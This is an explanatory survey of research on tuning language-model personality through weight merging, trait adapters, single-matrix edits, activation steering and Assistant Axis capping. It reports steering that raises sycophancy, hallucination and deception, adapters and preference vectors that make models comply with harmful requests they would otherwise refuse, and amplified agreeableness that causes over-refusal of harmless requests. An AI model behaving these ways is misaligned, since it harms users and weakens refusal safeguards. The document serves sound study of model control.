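DaRE (drop and rescale) reduced the problem. It sets a random share $p$ of the entries in each vector to zero and divides the rest by $1-p$, so that each entry keeps its original value on average. With $p = 0.5$, the changes 0.02, −0.01, 0.03 and 0.01 might become 0.04, 0, 0 and 0.02. Because the random choice differs for each vector, fewer weights receive changes for all five traits. DaRE raised the average correlation from 0.58 to 0.65. Neuroticism improved most, from 0.42 to 0.56, while openness stayed at 0.55. Another merging technique, which discards small changes and resolves conflicts over sign, made almost no difference by itself.

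Interference is probably only part of the reason for the lower correlation. The single-vector tests ran up to $\alpha = 2$ and these only up to 0.4, so each trait changed less. Ordinary variation in the scores would therefore weaken the correlation more, even if the vectors did not overlap.

Plain written instructions did better on the questionnaire than any of the merged models. Prompts that described the five traits with graded adjectives, such as "very talkative" or "a bit talkative", gave an average correlation of 0.83, and longer descriptions written by ChatGPT gave 0.89. Merging with DaRE matched prompting only on the vocabulary of the models' self-descriptions, where both had correlations of about 0.3. Sun and colleagues object to prompts because they are sensitive to small changes in wording and lose influence in long conversations. That may be a good reason to prefer weight changes,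 but their experiments did not include long conversations.

### Subtracting a trait

Sun and colleagues also set $\alpha = -1$ in the formula to test whether removing a high level of a trait would produce a low one, and the reverse. The scores, again from 1 to 5, were as follows.

| Trait | Original | High vector added | Low vector added | High vector subtracted | Low vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
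| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.06 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.02 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 1.33 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

If subtracting a vector had an equal and opposite effect to adding it, subtracting the high-extraversion vector would lower the extraversion score by 1.68, from 2.80 to 1.12. The measured score was close, at 1.35. Subtracting the low-extraversion vector would raise the score by 0.85, to 3.65, but the measured score was 2.75, slightly below the original.

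In Sun and colleagues' results, subtracting a low-trait vector lowered the corresponding score for all five traits, by between 0.05 (extraversion) and 0.82 (neuroticism) relative to the original model. They write that it increased the scores, but this is true only in comparison with the models from which they had subtracted the high-trait vector, which scored even lower.

The figures are easier to understand as the sum of two effects. For extraversion, the scores after the two subtractions average 2.05, which is 0.75 below the original, and each score is 0.70 from that average. Subtracting either vector thus lowered the score by about 0.75 points and also moved it 0.70 points in the expected direction. For each of the other four traits, the drop common to both subtractions is more than twice as large as the shift in the expected direction.

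According to Sun and colleagues, each vector contains conversational habits and ways of expressing emotion along with its trait, so subtracting it removes some of those too. This explains the shared loss. The interview prompt asked every model to imagine being a real person, but after subtraction the models produced disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". GPT-4o probably gave such answers low marks for every trait, including neuroticism. If so, the low scores partly reflect that the model no longer answers as a person, and they are weak evidence of whether it has become introverted or calm.

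### Adapters that work in both directions

Subtraction might work better if the fine-tuning data differed only in the trait. Baines, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026) came much closer to this in *Persona Cartography*. For each of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with between 4 and 32 billion weights, they trained one adapter to amplify each Big Five trait and another to suppress it. They ran their fullest set of tests on the same 8-billion-weight Llama that Sun and colleagues had used.

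Their procedure, adapted from a method for training a whole character, starts with a short first-person description of the model, for example as high in extraversion and not varying on the other four traits. A teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, writes two answers to each question, one that fits the description and one that does not, and preference training teaches the adapter to favour the first. In the second stage, the model reflects on its own character and converses with itself in character, and supervised fine-tuning on these texts reinforces the trait. The aim is to change how the model describes itself as well as how it acts.

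The important modification was having the teacher write the rejected answers as well as the good ones. Baines and colleagues had first used rejected answers written by Llama itself. Each pair then differed in everything that distinguishes the two models' writing, and training can pick up any of those differences. When the teacher writes both answers, the trait is the main difference left. They found that this gave cleaner results with fewer effects on other traits, and made amplifiers and suppressors push in opposite directions.

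Scaling an adapter means adding $\alpha BA$ to the weights instead of $BA$, and inverting it means setting $\alpha$ to −1. To combine adapters, Baines and colleagues add up their products:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \alpha_1 B_1A_1 + \alpha_2 B_2A_2 + \dots$$

Each of the ten Llama adapters moved its own trait more than any other. Llama's amplifiers had a negative cosine similarity with the matching suppressors, so they were partial opposites in weight space. In tests on Gemma, an inverted neuroticism amplifier had much the same effect as a neuroticism suppressor. The contrast with Sun and colleagues' vectors suggests that whether subtraction can work depends largely on the training data.

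Combinations were roughly additive. When Baines and colleagues gave Llama a conscientiousness suppressor and an extraversion amplifier together, its score for each of these traits was close to the score with that trait's adapter alone. Its scores for the other three traits were harder to predict. *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026), an informal replication on the small Qwen3.5-4B, measured how adapters affect traits other than their target. Of ten adapters trained from the same trait descriptions, eight moved their own trait most and in the intended direction. The extraversion amplifier raised extraversion 64% of the way from the original model's score to the maximum, but it also raised agreeableness 39% of the way to its maximum and lowered conscientiousness 35% of the way to its minimum. Each figure rests on only 24 answers, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

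Baines and colleagues found that their adapters could be very small. The effect on the traits remained strong when they reduced the adapters' width from 64 to 1 after training. They also applied the scaling formula to Llama's own post-training to make a model only a quarter of the way from the raw text predictor to the finished assistant, and the adapters still worked on it.

Increasing the coefficients eventually reduces a model's ability. With five adapters on Llama, scores on a broad knowledge test mostly stayed stable while the coefficients summed to about 2 or less, but were much more likely to fall above that. Sun and colleagues found a similar limit on the same model, although a coefficient of 1 represents a different amount of weight change in each study, depending on how far training moved the weights. Bigger models lost much less ability for the same change in a trait.

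A side experiment shows the decline step by step. Baines and colleagues trained adapters for a model whose training text all dated from before 1930, and asked it how to resist returning to a distracting place or habit. Without an adapter, the model recommended finding a counter-attraction, such as hunting and fishing. With an adapter that suppresses conscientiousness, set to 1.5 times its trained strength, the answer was a long complaint that distraction spoiled its comfort and its temper. At twice the trained strength, the entire answer was "by not going back."

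### Frustration, refusals and drift

The adapters also changed behaviours, such as frustration, that matter more to users than questionnaire scores do. Soligo and colleagues had reported in *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) that Google's Gemma-3-27B becomes increasingly distressed when it can't solve a problem. They traced part of this to post-training. When they had models continue replies that began neutrally, the post-trained Gemma became highly frustrated in 6% of cases and the version without post-training in 2%, while comparable Qwen and OLMo assistants never did. As a remedy, they tested fine-tuning on calm answers to numerical puzzles.

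Baines and colleagues repeated the frustration test with impossible problems and eight-turn conversations. In one reply, Gemma declared the puzzle flawed and wrote "Help. I am tired." The neuroticism suppressor reduced this frustration and the amplifier increased it. The adapter came from a general description of neuroticism, not from examples of calm puzzle-solving, so here changing a trait also changed a specific behaviour, as the developers hoped. According to *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, Google's next model, Gemma 4, does not seem to get as frustrated, though the testers did not know what Google had changed.

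Baines and colleagues found that suppressing agreeableness in Llama made the model comply with harmful requests more often, even though a less agreeable assistant might be expected to refuse more requests. Their description of agreeableness included altruism and concern for others as well as trust and compliance, and the suppressor weakened all of them together. A developer who used it to reduce flattery could end up with an assistant that shows less concern for the people its answers might hurt.

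On a second test, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar, amplifying agreeableness reduced harmful compliance but made Llama refuse more of the harmless requests. Amplifying conscientiousness had little effect on either rate. When Baines and colleagues combined the two amplifiers at suitable strengths, harmful compliance fell and refusals of harmless requests barely rose. Adding the separate effects together would have predicted roughly the same result as amplifying agreeableness alone, including the extra refusals. Trait scores may add up approximately, but refusing is a yes-or-no outcome, and a small change to the model can alter its decision on one request but not another. A developer would therefore have to test every combination on the behaviours that matter, and this one has so far succeeded on a single small model.

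Baines and colleagues also tested whether an adapter could keep a trait steady during a conversation, which is a form of smoothing. They scored Llama's openness over 15 turns, in 20 conversations for each method. The unmodified model's openness varied a great deal. A system prompt lowered it at first, but it drifted back towards its usual level. With the openness suppressor, it fell and then stayed nearly constant. Activation capping, which limits one component of a model's activations, had the same effect but made answers slightly less coherent. They did not adjust the methods to equal strength, so the comparison can't show which is best, but it supports the complaint that the influence of prompts fades.

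### The control adapter

Some of these changes may have little to do with personality. As a control, Baines and colleagues trained an eleventh adapter with the same procedure, using a description that told the model not to vary on any of the five traits. If the procedure had no effect of its own, this adapter should have left the model's behaviour unchanged.

The control adapter changed several behaviours, including Gemma's frustration. The clearest case was the assistant apologising when a user objected to a correct answer. The control adapter changed the rate of these mistaken apologies almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did, so most of the amplifier's effect on apologies came from the training procedure and only a small part came from agreeableness itself.

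Baines and colleagues are not sure why the control had such an effect. An instruction not to vary on any trait may give the model a recognisable manner, perhaps a careful and accommodating one. Another part of the procedure could also be responsible, such as the teacher's style or the long sessions of self-reflection.

They looked for a trace of the training procedure in the weights using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points differs most. Four of the main directions had amplifiers on one side of the original model and their suppressors on the other, as expected of traits. The last and smallest direction separated the original from all ten trait adapters. When they shifted the adapters along this direction to subtract what looked like a by-product of training, the adapters stopped expressing their traits. The by-product was evidently harder to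 separate from the traits than it had appeared from the geometry.

Sun and colleagues had no such control. Fine-tuning an eleventh Llama model on dialogues with no marked personality would have shown how much of each personality vector was dialogue style, and directly tested their explanation of the failed subtractions.

The Big Five may also be the wrong traits to adjust, since psychologists derived them from people. Baines and colleagues collected 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each with Llama, had the model answer a 72-item questionnaire at the end of each, and looked for groups of answers that rose and fell together. They found four, which they named tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution (roughly, how carefully a model qualifies its claims). They then trained one adapter to amplify initiative and another to suppress it. The amplifier worked, but the suppressor was weaker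 and less specific, and both made the model less cautious in its claims. On this first attempt, traits drawn from the model's own behaviour were no easier to adjust separately than the Big Five.

### Sycophancy in a single weight matrix

Fine-tuning changes many layers of a network, so it can easily alter behaviours other than the intended one. For sycophancy, a much narrower edit may be enough. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* (2026), Noël examined eleven open assistants with 1 to 14 billion weights and traced the behaviour in ten of them to a single weight matrix, a large table of numbers inside one layer.

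Noël's method needs no fine-tuned model to subtract. Any matrix $W$ is a sum of simple components, ordered by size:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each component responds to one pattern in its input ($v_i$) and adds one pattern to its output ($u_i$), with strength $\sigma_i$. In the simplest case, the edit changes only the first and largest component:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \alpha\,\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$$

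This is the earlier scaling formula with a component of the matrix in place of the weight difference. A negative $\alpha$ shrinks the component and a positive one enlarges it.

Noël measured sycophancy with forced-choice questions. Shrinking the dominant part of the right matrix steadily reduced the sycophancy rate, and a companion paper, Noël's *Belief Without Justification*, reports reductions of 31 to 77 percentage points. Enlarging it raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral questions. Since the behaviour moved both ways, the matrix does more than reflect a decision made elsewhere in the network. The edit failed on Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the tendency to comply was spread over many components. Noël had predicted this from the model's weights before testing its behaviour.

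Strong edits damaged the models' other abilities, and the damage did not grow in proportion to $\alpha$. Noël proposes keeping $\alpha$ far below $1/\text{SNR}$, where SNR (the signal-to-noise ratio) measures how far the dominant part of the layer stands out from the rest. For a layer with an SNR of 5, that means changes well under 20%. One small model, Gemma-4-E2B, became both less sycophantic and better at reasoning, so edits do not always reduce ability.

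Other researchers have found it useful to train neurons in several layers. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes a correction for sycophancy in two Gemma 2 models that trains about 3% of the neurons considered, chosen by how strongly they signal the behaviour. This doesn't contradict Noël's result, because a signal that arises in one layer can remain readable in later ones.

A forced choice between a true answer and the user's false one also measures only part of what people mean by sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that giving in to a user's claims and flattering the user correspond to separate directions in a model's activations. An edit that stops an assistant from agreeing that 7 × 8 is 54 might therefore not reduce its praise for weak essays.

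## Adding a trait direction to a model's activations

A steering vector changes a model's activations, usually at one layer, without changing its weights. Removing the vector immediately restores the original model, and a developer can make the model agreeable for one user and blunt for another without a second copy of the weights. Making a vector usually takes a few hundred sample answers and no training.

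### How a steering vector works

Many studies follow a method from Anthropic's *persona vectors*. According to *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns a description of a trait into five pairs of opposed instructions, such as one to flatter the user and one to be candid, and writes 40 questions that should bring out the trait. The model under study answers half of these questions under both kinds of instruction while the researchers record its activations. The other half are for testing the vector.

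Write $D^+$ for the responses that show the trait, $D^-$ for those that don't, and $h_\ell(x)$ for the activations at layer $\ell$, averaged over the words of response $x$. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups' averages:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+} h_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-} h_\ell(x)$$

Both groups answer the same questions, so most of the questions' effect on the activations cancels out. To apply the vector, the developer replaces $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$ at every generation step, and the later layers use the altered activations. The coefficient $\alpha$ plays the same role as in weight scaling, and a negative value should weaken the trait.

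Suppose a layer had only two activations. Two agreeable answers give (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). Two candid answers give (1, 2) and (3, 4), which average (2, 3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the vector for agreeableness, (3, −1). If a new question produces activations of (2, 2), steering changes them as follows.

| $\alpha$ | Steered activations |
|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 3) |
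| 0 | (2, 2) |
| 1 | (5, 1) |
| 2 | (8, 0) |
| 10 | (32, −8) |

At $\alpha = 1$ the activations are close to those of a typical agreeable answer. The second number has fallen too, because it happened to be lower in the agreeable examples. If that number also affected how precise an answer is, steering for agreeableness would make the model vaguer. At $\alpha = 10$ the activations are far from all four examples, and the later layers receive input unlike anything they received in training.

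### Fifty behaviours in one model

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, November 2025) tested this method on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, always steering at layer 15. The behaviours fell into five categories: style and format (such as capital letters), stock characters (such as a pirate or a vegan advocate), personality traits (including the Big Five), misaligned behaviours (such as deception, sycophancy and hallucination), and public figures (such as Marie Curie and Albert Einstein).

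For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts to elicit it and five to elicit the opposite or neutral behaviour, then paired each prompt with 20 questions, which gave 200 examples per vector. They tested each behaviour on 1,000 prompts, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance. For comparison, they told the same Llama model who or what to be. The average trait scores were as follows.

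| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for style and format varied. Steering reliably produced double spacing but often did worse than prompting on capital letters. Individual behaviours varied more than the averages suggest. Steering beat prompting by more than 60 points for hallucination but fell 40 to 60 points short for the Marie Curie and doctor personas.

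Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge that a particular identity requires. Llama has that knowledge, since it plays Marie Curie well when told to. Steering fails to bring it out, possibly because the vector is an average over a hundred answers. Averaging keeps what the answers share, perhaps an earnest scientific tone, and loses facts that appear in only one or two of them.

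The steering coefficient mattered as much as the category. Bas and Novak tried values from 1 to 20 and found that trait expression usually rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate value and then declined. Coherence and relevance kept falling as the coefficient increased, and were close to zero at the largest values. Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and relevance was 44.0 and around 80. If those trials include the largest coefficients, a well-chosen coefficient would do better than these averages.

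The coefficient sweep also produced a different ranking from the table above. In the sweep, stock characters and style had the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner. Bas and Novak do not reconcile the two rankings. Only the public figures did badly in both, so the evidence that steering suits traits better than characters is weaker than their title suggests.

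The size of the gap between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well a vector steered the model (the correlation was −0.045). Collecting more examples was more useful. For the vegan advocate, a vector made from more examples could be applied at higher coefficients before the answers became incoherent.

Bas and Novak list fine-tuning among their methods but report no scores for it. Feng and colleagues compare steering with fine-tuning for the Big Five traits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used a test of about 90 situations per trait and added the scores for a trait's high and low versions. Steering averaged 9.60, fine-tuning with an adapter 9.61, a prompt with a longer description written by a model 9.43, and a prompt with one adjective 8.39. Fine-tuned answers varied somewhat less. The test can show that steering produces a strong trait, but the best methods score too close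 to the top of the scale for it to rank them finely.

### Strong, weak and resistant traits

How much a vector can change a trait depends on how strongly the model shows that trait before steering. Feng and colleagues scored steered models' answers from 0 to 100, and the figures below cover five of their ten vectors.

| Trait | $\alpha = -1$ | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
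| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The model was already dependable and calm, so these vectors could only reduce those traits. Self-interest was hard to increase, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. But not all bad traits are hard to increase, since their carelessness vector raised the model's carelessness score from 2.8 to 96.2.

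Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, mapped 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points from it, and steerable if it started lower and gained at least 10. They called the rest intractable. Qwen had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable ones and one intractable one, but gpt-oss had only 18 steerable ones. All nine traits of a diligent assistant, such as resourcefulness and curiosity, were natural in both models.

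Steering increased exaggeration the most in both models. It also greatly increased sycophancy and hallucination in at least one of them. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked ten of 17 therapist traits as undesirable, including premature reassurance and excessive validation, and all ten were steerable in Qwen or gpt-oss. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly brings out behaviour that departs from what training made normal. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, since a trait that starts above 70 has little room to rise and they used no negative coefficients. The figures for calmness and dependability suggest that a developer can still weaken a natural trait.

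Zeng and colleagues also added pairs of vectors to Qwen at full strength, covering all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In 64 pairs both traits stayed strong, in 67 one dominated, and in 40 both fell by more than 20 points. Both traits were steerable in all 40 of those pairs. Using both vectors at full strength makes the total change larger, so some of these pairs might work at lower coefficients.

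### The cost of steering hard

Damage from steering is easy to see in a summary because a reader can check the summary against the original text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights as the models summarised messages, news articles and scientific papers. They adjusted topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity with coefficients from −5 to 5.

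The summaries got worse when the steering strength passed about 2 in either direction. The models first invented facts that suited the direction of steering, then at greater strengths repeated words associated with it. Steering for sentiment led to more invention than steering for readability. This makes sense, because a model can put a sad story into plain words without changing any facts, but may have to make something up to tell it cheerfully. Toxicity barely changed until the text was breaking down, probably because of safety training. Larger models could be steered more strongly before their summaries got worse.

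Prompting had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the smallest Llama scored −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 when asked to be positive. Steering raised the score to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2, so it had the greater range. In larger models, the two methods were about equally effective. A combination worked best at moderate strengths. With a matching prompt, Gemma 12B needed a coefficient of only 0.5 for a change in sentiment that took about 1.5 with steering alone. (Coefficients from different studies are not comparable, because the vectors differ in length.)

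Steering can also affect abilities that seem unrelated to personality. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) induced high and low levels of each Big Five trait in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, by boosting or suppressing selected neurons rather than adding a single vector. All ten settings raised the models' average score on a test of following instructions, by 10.9 to 15.1 percentage points, but lowered their average score on a test of difficult reasoning. Introversion lowered the reasoning score most, by 39.5 points from an average of about 62%.

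Extraversion and introversion are unlikely to both make a model better at following instructions, so the intervention itself probably explains part of these changes, much as the control adapter changed behaviour without targeting a trait. A test with randomly chosen neurons would help separate the trait's effect from the intervention's. The trait does matter somewhat, since the gap between high and low settings averaged about 12 points for openness and only 4 for neuroticism. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effects on reasoning were largest at 7 billion weights and close to noise at 14 billion.

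Feng and colleagues found almost no loss, with one model's accuracy on a broad knowledge test going from 71% to 70%. However, their system lets the model set its own coefficients for each conversation, and it set them near zero on knowledge questions. The result supports switching steering off when it isn't needed, but is little evidence of how active steering affects accuracy.

Researchers have also tried narrower interventions. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that steering only certain attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between words, controlled a persona with much less loss of coherence. Another approach limits an activation instead of adding to it, so that ordinary answers stay the same.

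A model may score high on a trait without acting on it. *Persona Vectors in Games* reports that steering models for altruism and forgiveness in economic games changed both their choices and the reasons they gave, but the two did not always change together. An LLM judge that reads only the reasons could therefore overestimate how generous a model has become.

### When the active persona changes

Researchers usually make a steering vector from the default assistant persona. In *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, researchers made vectors for the same traits under different personas and found that the direction for assertiveness, for example, depended on the persona. These differences were associated with differences in how the models responded to steering, so a vector tested on the assistant may become less reliable as the model moves away from that persona.

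The effect can be worse than a loss of strength. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had the default assistant in Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks drawn from a pool of 6,000. They used its choices to score how much it favoured each task, then fitted a formula that predicts the score $\hat{\mu}$ from the activations $x$:

$$\hat{\mu} = w \cdot x + b$$

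The weights $w$ form a direction in the model's activations, called the preference vector. Adding this vector to the activations on the words describing one task, and subtracting it from those on the words describing the other, controlled which task the model chose. Averaged over six other personas, the model's chance of choosing the steered task rose from about 5% at the lowest setting to about 95% at the highest.

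One of the six was an evil persona, whose preferences were slightly opposed to the assistant's. The formula scored harmless tasks higher than harmful ones under the assistant, and the reverse under the evil persona. The direction apparently tracks whatever the current persona favours. When Gilg and colleagues added it during open-ended conversation, the evil persona became more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian, but the assistant's measured evilness stayed at the bottom of the scale.

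A developer who measured only the assistant's evilness would have missed this effect. Other measures did show a risk, since steering with the same vector could also make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse and make it less likely to point out ethical problems. The evidence on steering comes from one model. In the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B, a similar direction predicted preferences well, but adding it did not control the model's choices in the same way.

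### Steering against sycophancy with a sceptical role

The usual way to steer against sycophancy is to make a vector from sycophantic and honest answers and subtract it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested whether vectors for general roles, taken from *The Assistant Axis* (2026) and made without examples of sycophancy, would work as well. Each vector points from the default assistant towards a character such as a sceptic or a judge.

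Models chose between two answers to a philosophical question after the user had stated a view. Without steering, Gemma 2 27B sided with the user 59.7% of the time and Qwen 3 32B did so 84% of the time. Steering changed both rates.

| Vector | Gemma (percentage points) | Qwen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Made from sycophancy data | −8.9 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −9.6 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −8.7 | −16.6 |
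| Judge | −9.3 | −4.4 |

By this measure, the three roles matched the purpose-built vector on Gemma and achieved about 62% of its effect on Qwen. The researchers' main measure was how strongly a model favoured the agreeing answer over the other, on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the roles achieved 68% of the purpose-built effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. The two measures differ because Qwen's initial preference for agreeing was so strong that it could weaken considerably without changing the answer. Some of the weakening may also not depend on the vector's direction. Ten random vectors, added to Qwen with the same coefficient, produced about 40% as much weakening on average, although they lowered the rate of agreement by only 1.6 points.

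A model that contradicts everyone would do well on this test, so it also matters whether a steered model still agrees with a user who is right. According to the study's first abstract, the role vectors preserved accuracy in such cases and the purpose-built vector did not, but this difference came from a scoring error. The original scoring relied on keyword matching, which counted one answer as hedging although it plainly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4.

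An AI reviewer later regraded Qwen's answers to eight true and eight false claims. Qwen answered all 16 correctly without steering, and also with the purpose-built, Skeptic and Judge vectors. With the Devil's Advocate vector, it answered 13 correctly, and the other three answers were unclear. These results are enough to withdraw the original claim, but they don't show that steering never reduces accuracy, because the test had only 16 items and its one reviewer knew which vector was in use.

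The roles' names did not always match their effects. Steering towards a contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen the reduction came from steering away from it. Agreeable roles, such as a peacekeeper, did not reliably increase sycophancy. A developer using ready-made role vectors would still have to tune the strength and sign of each one on examples of sycophancy.

### Making a steered behaviour permanent

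Steering a model during training can build the effect into its weights. The post *persona vectors monitoring and controlling character traits* describes using this to stop fine-tuning from shifting a model's personality. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it in *VSPO* to teach a behaviour that a model rarely shows by itself.

One method starts from a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same question. This makes rare behaviours hard to teach. If the model gives in to a misleading user in every answer, no answer scores better than the rest and the model learns nothing from the question.

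Vector-steered policy optimisation, or VSPO, makes the group more varied. A stronger model first rewrites answers into 200 contrasting pairs, such as an expert and an elementary explanation of the same solution, and the researchers calculate a steering vector from them. During training, the model writes its answers at different coefficients $\beta$, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The reward for each answer is

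$$R = r_{\text{task}} + c\,\beta$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for a correct answer and $c$ is the importance of the behaviour. Suppose $c$ is 1, a correct answer earns 1, and the results for one question are as follows.

| $\beta$ | Correct? | Reward | Difference from the average of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | No | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| −0.15 | Yes | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 0 | No | 0 | −0.40 |
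| 0.15 | Yes | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | No | 0.30 | −0.10 |

Training most favours the correct answer written with moderate steering, and slightly discourages the wrong answer written with the strongest steering. It updates the model without the vector, and the model gradually learns to write answers like the favoured one without steering.

Zhang and colleagues tested VSPO mainly on Qwen3-4B. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, training for expert explanations raised the model's expertise score from 26.3 to 64.3 and its accuracy from 44.0% to 75.4%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with an added reward for expertise reached 30.6 for expertise and 63.5% for accuracy. Much of the gain in accuracy therefore comes from training on correct answers, which both methods do, while most of the gain in expertise comes from steering. When users supplied misleading context, the original model answered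 23.6% of questions correctly, and VSPO raised this to 64.2%.

The second part of the reward is based on the coefficient and does not check whether the answer shows the behaviour. If a vector for independence also carries rudeness, training will reward the rudeness too, unless the rudeness makes the answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the vector. Their test measures how well the trained model resists misleading users, but does not show whether it still accepts a correct suggestion.

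## Keeping a model within its normal range: capping the Assistant Axis

An ordinary steering vector changes every answer, including those that were already fine. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) describes a more selective method called activation capping, which changes a model's activations only when they pass a set limit. The limit applies along one direction, which runs from other characters towards the default assistant. This form of smoothing is meant to keep the model in the same persona whether a user asks about a spreadsheet or describes a trauma.

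### A map of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues studied three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. Each role had five system prompts, and they combined each prompt with the same 240 questions, giving 1,200 responses per role. One question was how the character views people who take credit for others' work.

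An LLM judge then sorted the responses by how fully the model had taken on the role. In a fully played role, the model never mentioned being an AI. The researchers averaged the activations at a middle layer for each role with enough usable responses, then applied principal component analysis to these averages. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

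The first direction was much the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. When the models answered the same questions without playing a persona, their activations lay very close to the consultants' end, but nearer the middle on the other main directions. Roughly, then, personas differed most in how much they resembled the default assistant.

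To measure this resemblance directly, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average default activation minus the average role activation:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{h}_r$$

Here $\bar{h}_r$ is the average for role $r$, and $R$ is the number of fully played roles. They calculated a separate axis for each layer. They preferred this definition to the first principal component because that component doesn't always pick out the assistant, for example in the older Llama 3.1 70B.

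Steering models along the axis changed their behaviour as expected. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. At the extreme, this steering tended to make models write mystical, theatrical prose whatever their role. Steering models that had not yet had post-training towards the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often in religious terms. This fits the persona selection model's proposal that post-training builds on characters the network has already learned.

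### Which conversations move a model

In persona drift, a model moves away from its default persona during a conversation. Researchers had seen this in earlier models. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a 2024 study by Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when a Llama 2 model talked to itself.

Lu and colleagues had three other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. Coding conversations kept all three tested models near the assistant end of the axis, and writing conversations mostly did too. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them well away from it. Philosophy moved Llama the most. Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because the simulated users asked for particular creative voices.

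They also found that the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next answer's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. "Drift" is therefore slightly misleading, because the model mostly responds to the latest message, and long conversations move it largely because the messages change. In one conversation that began far from the Assistant end of the axis, ordinary practical questions brought Qwen back to its usual range.

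Coding may be less stable in real use than in these short conversations. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the history of a real 1,242-turn programming session up to various points, then asked unrelated questions, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. The models also answered these questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like the answers were, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The drop often appeared at the first point measured and did not grow steadily.

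Ding and colleagues scored the models' words, not their activations, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier one. The change is milder than "drift" may suggest. A model might say it has no preferences after filler text, but pick Python after hours of debugging. Many users would prefer the second answer. But the session history also caused practical problems in plain chat, where some models ignored instructions about output format and wrote much longer answers.

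### Distance from the assistant and harmful answers

A model that has left its default persona is not necessarily dangerous. To measure the risk, Lu and colleagues paired each of the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, producing 2,750 opening exchanges. They followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, one at a time, and recorded how often the model gave a harmful answer.

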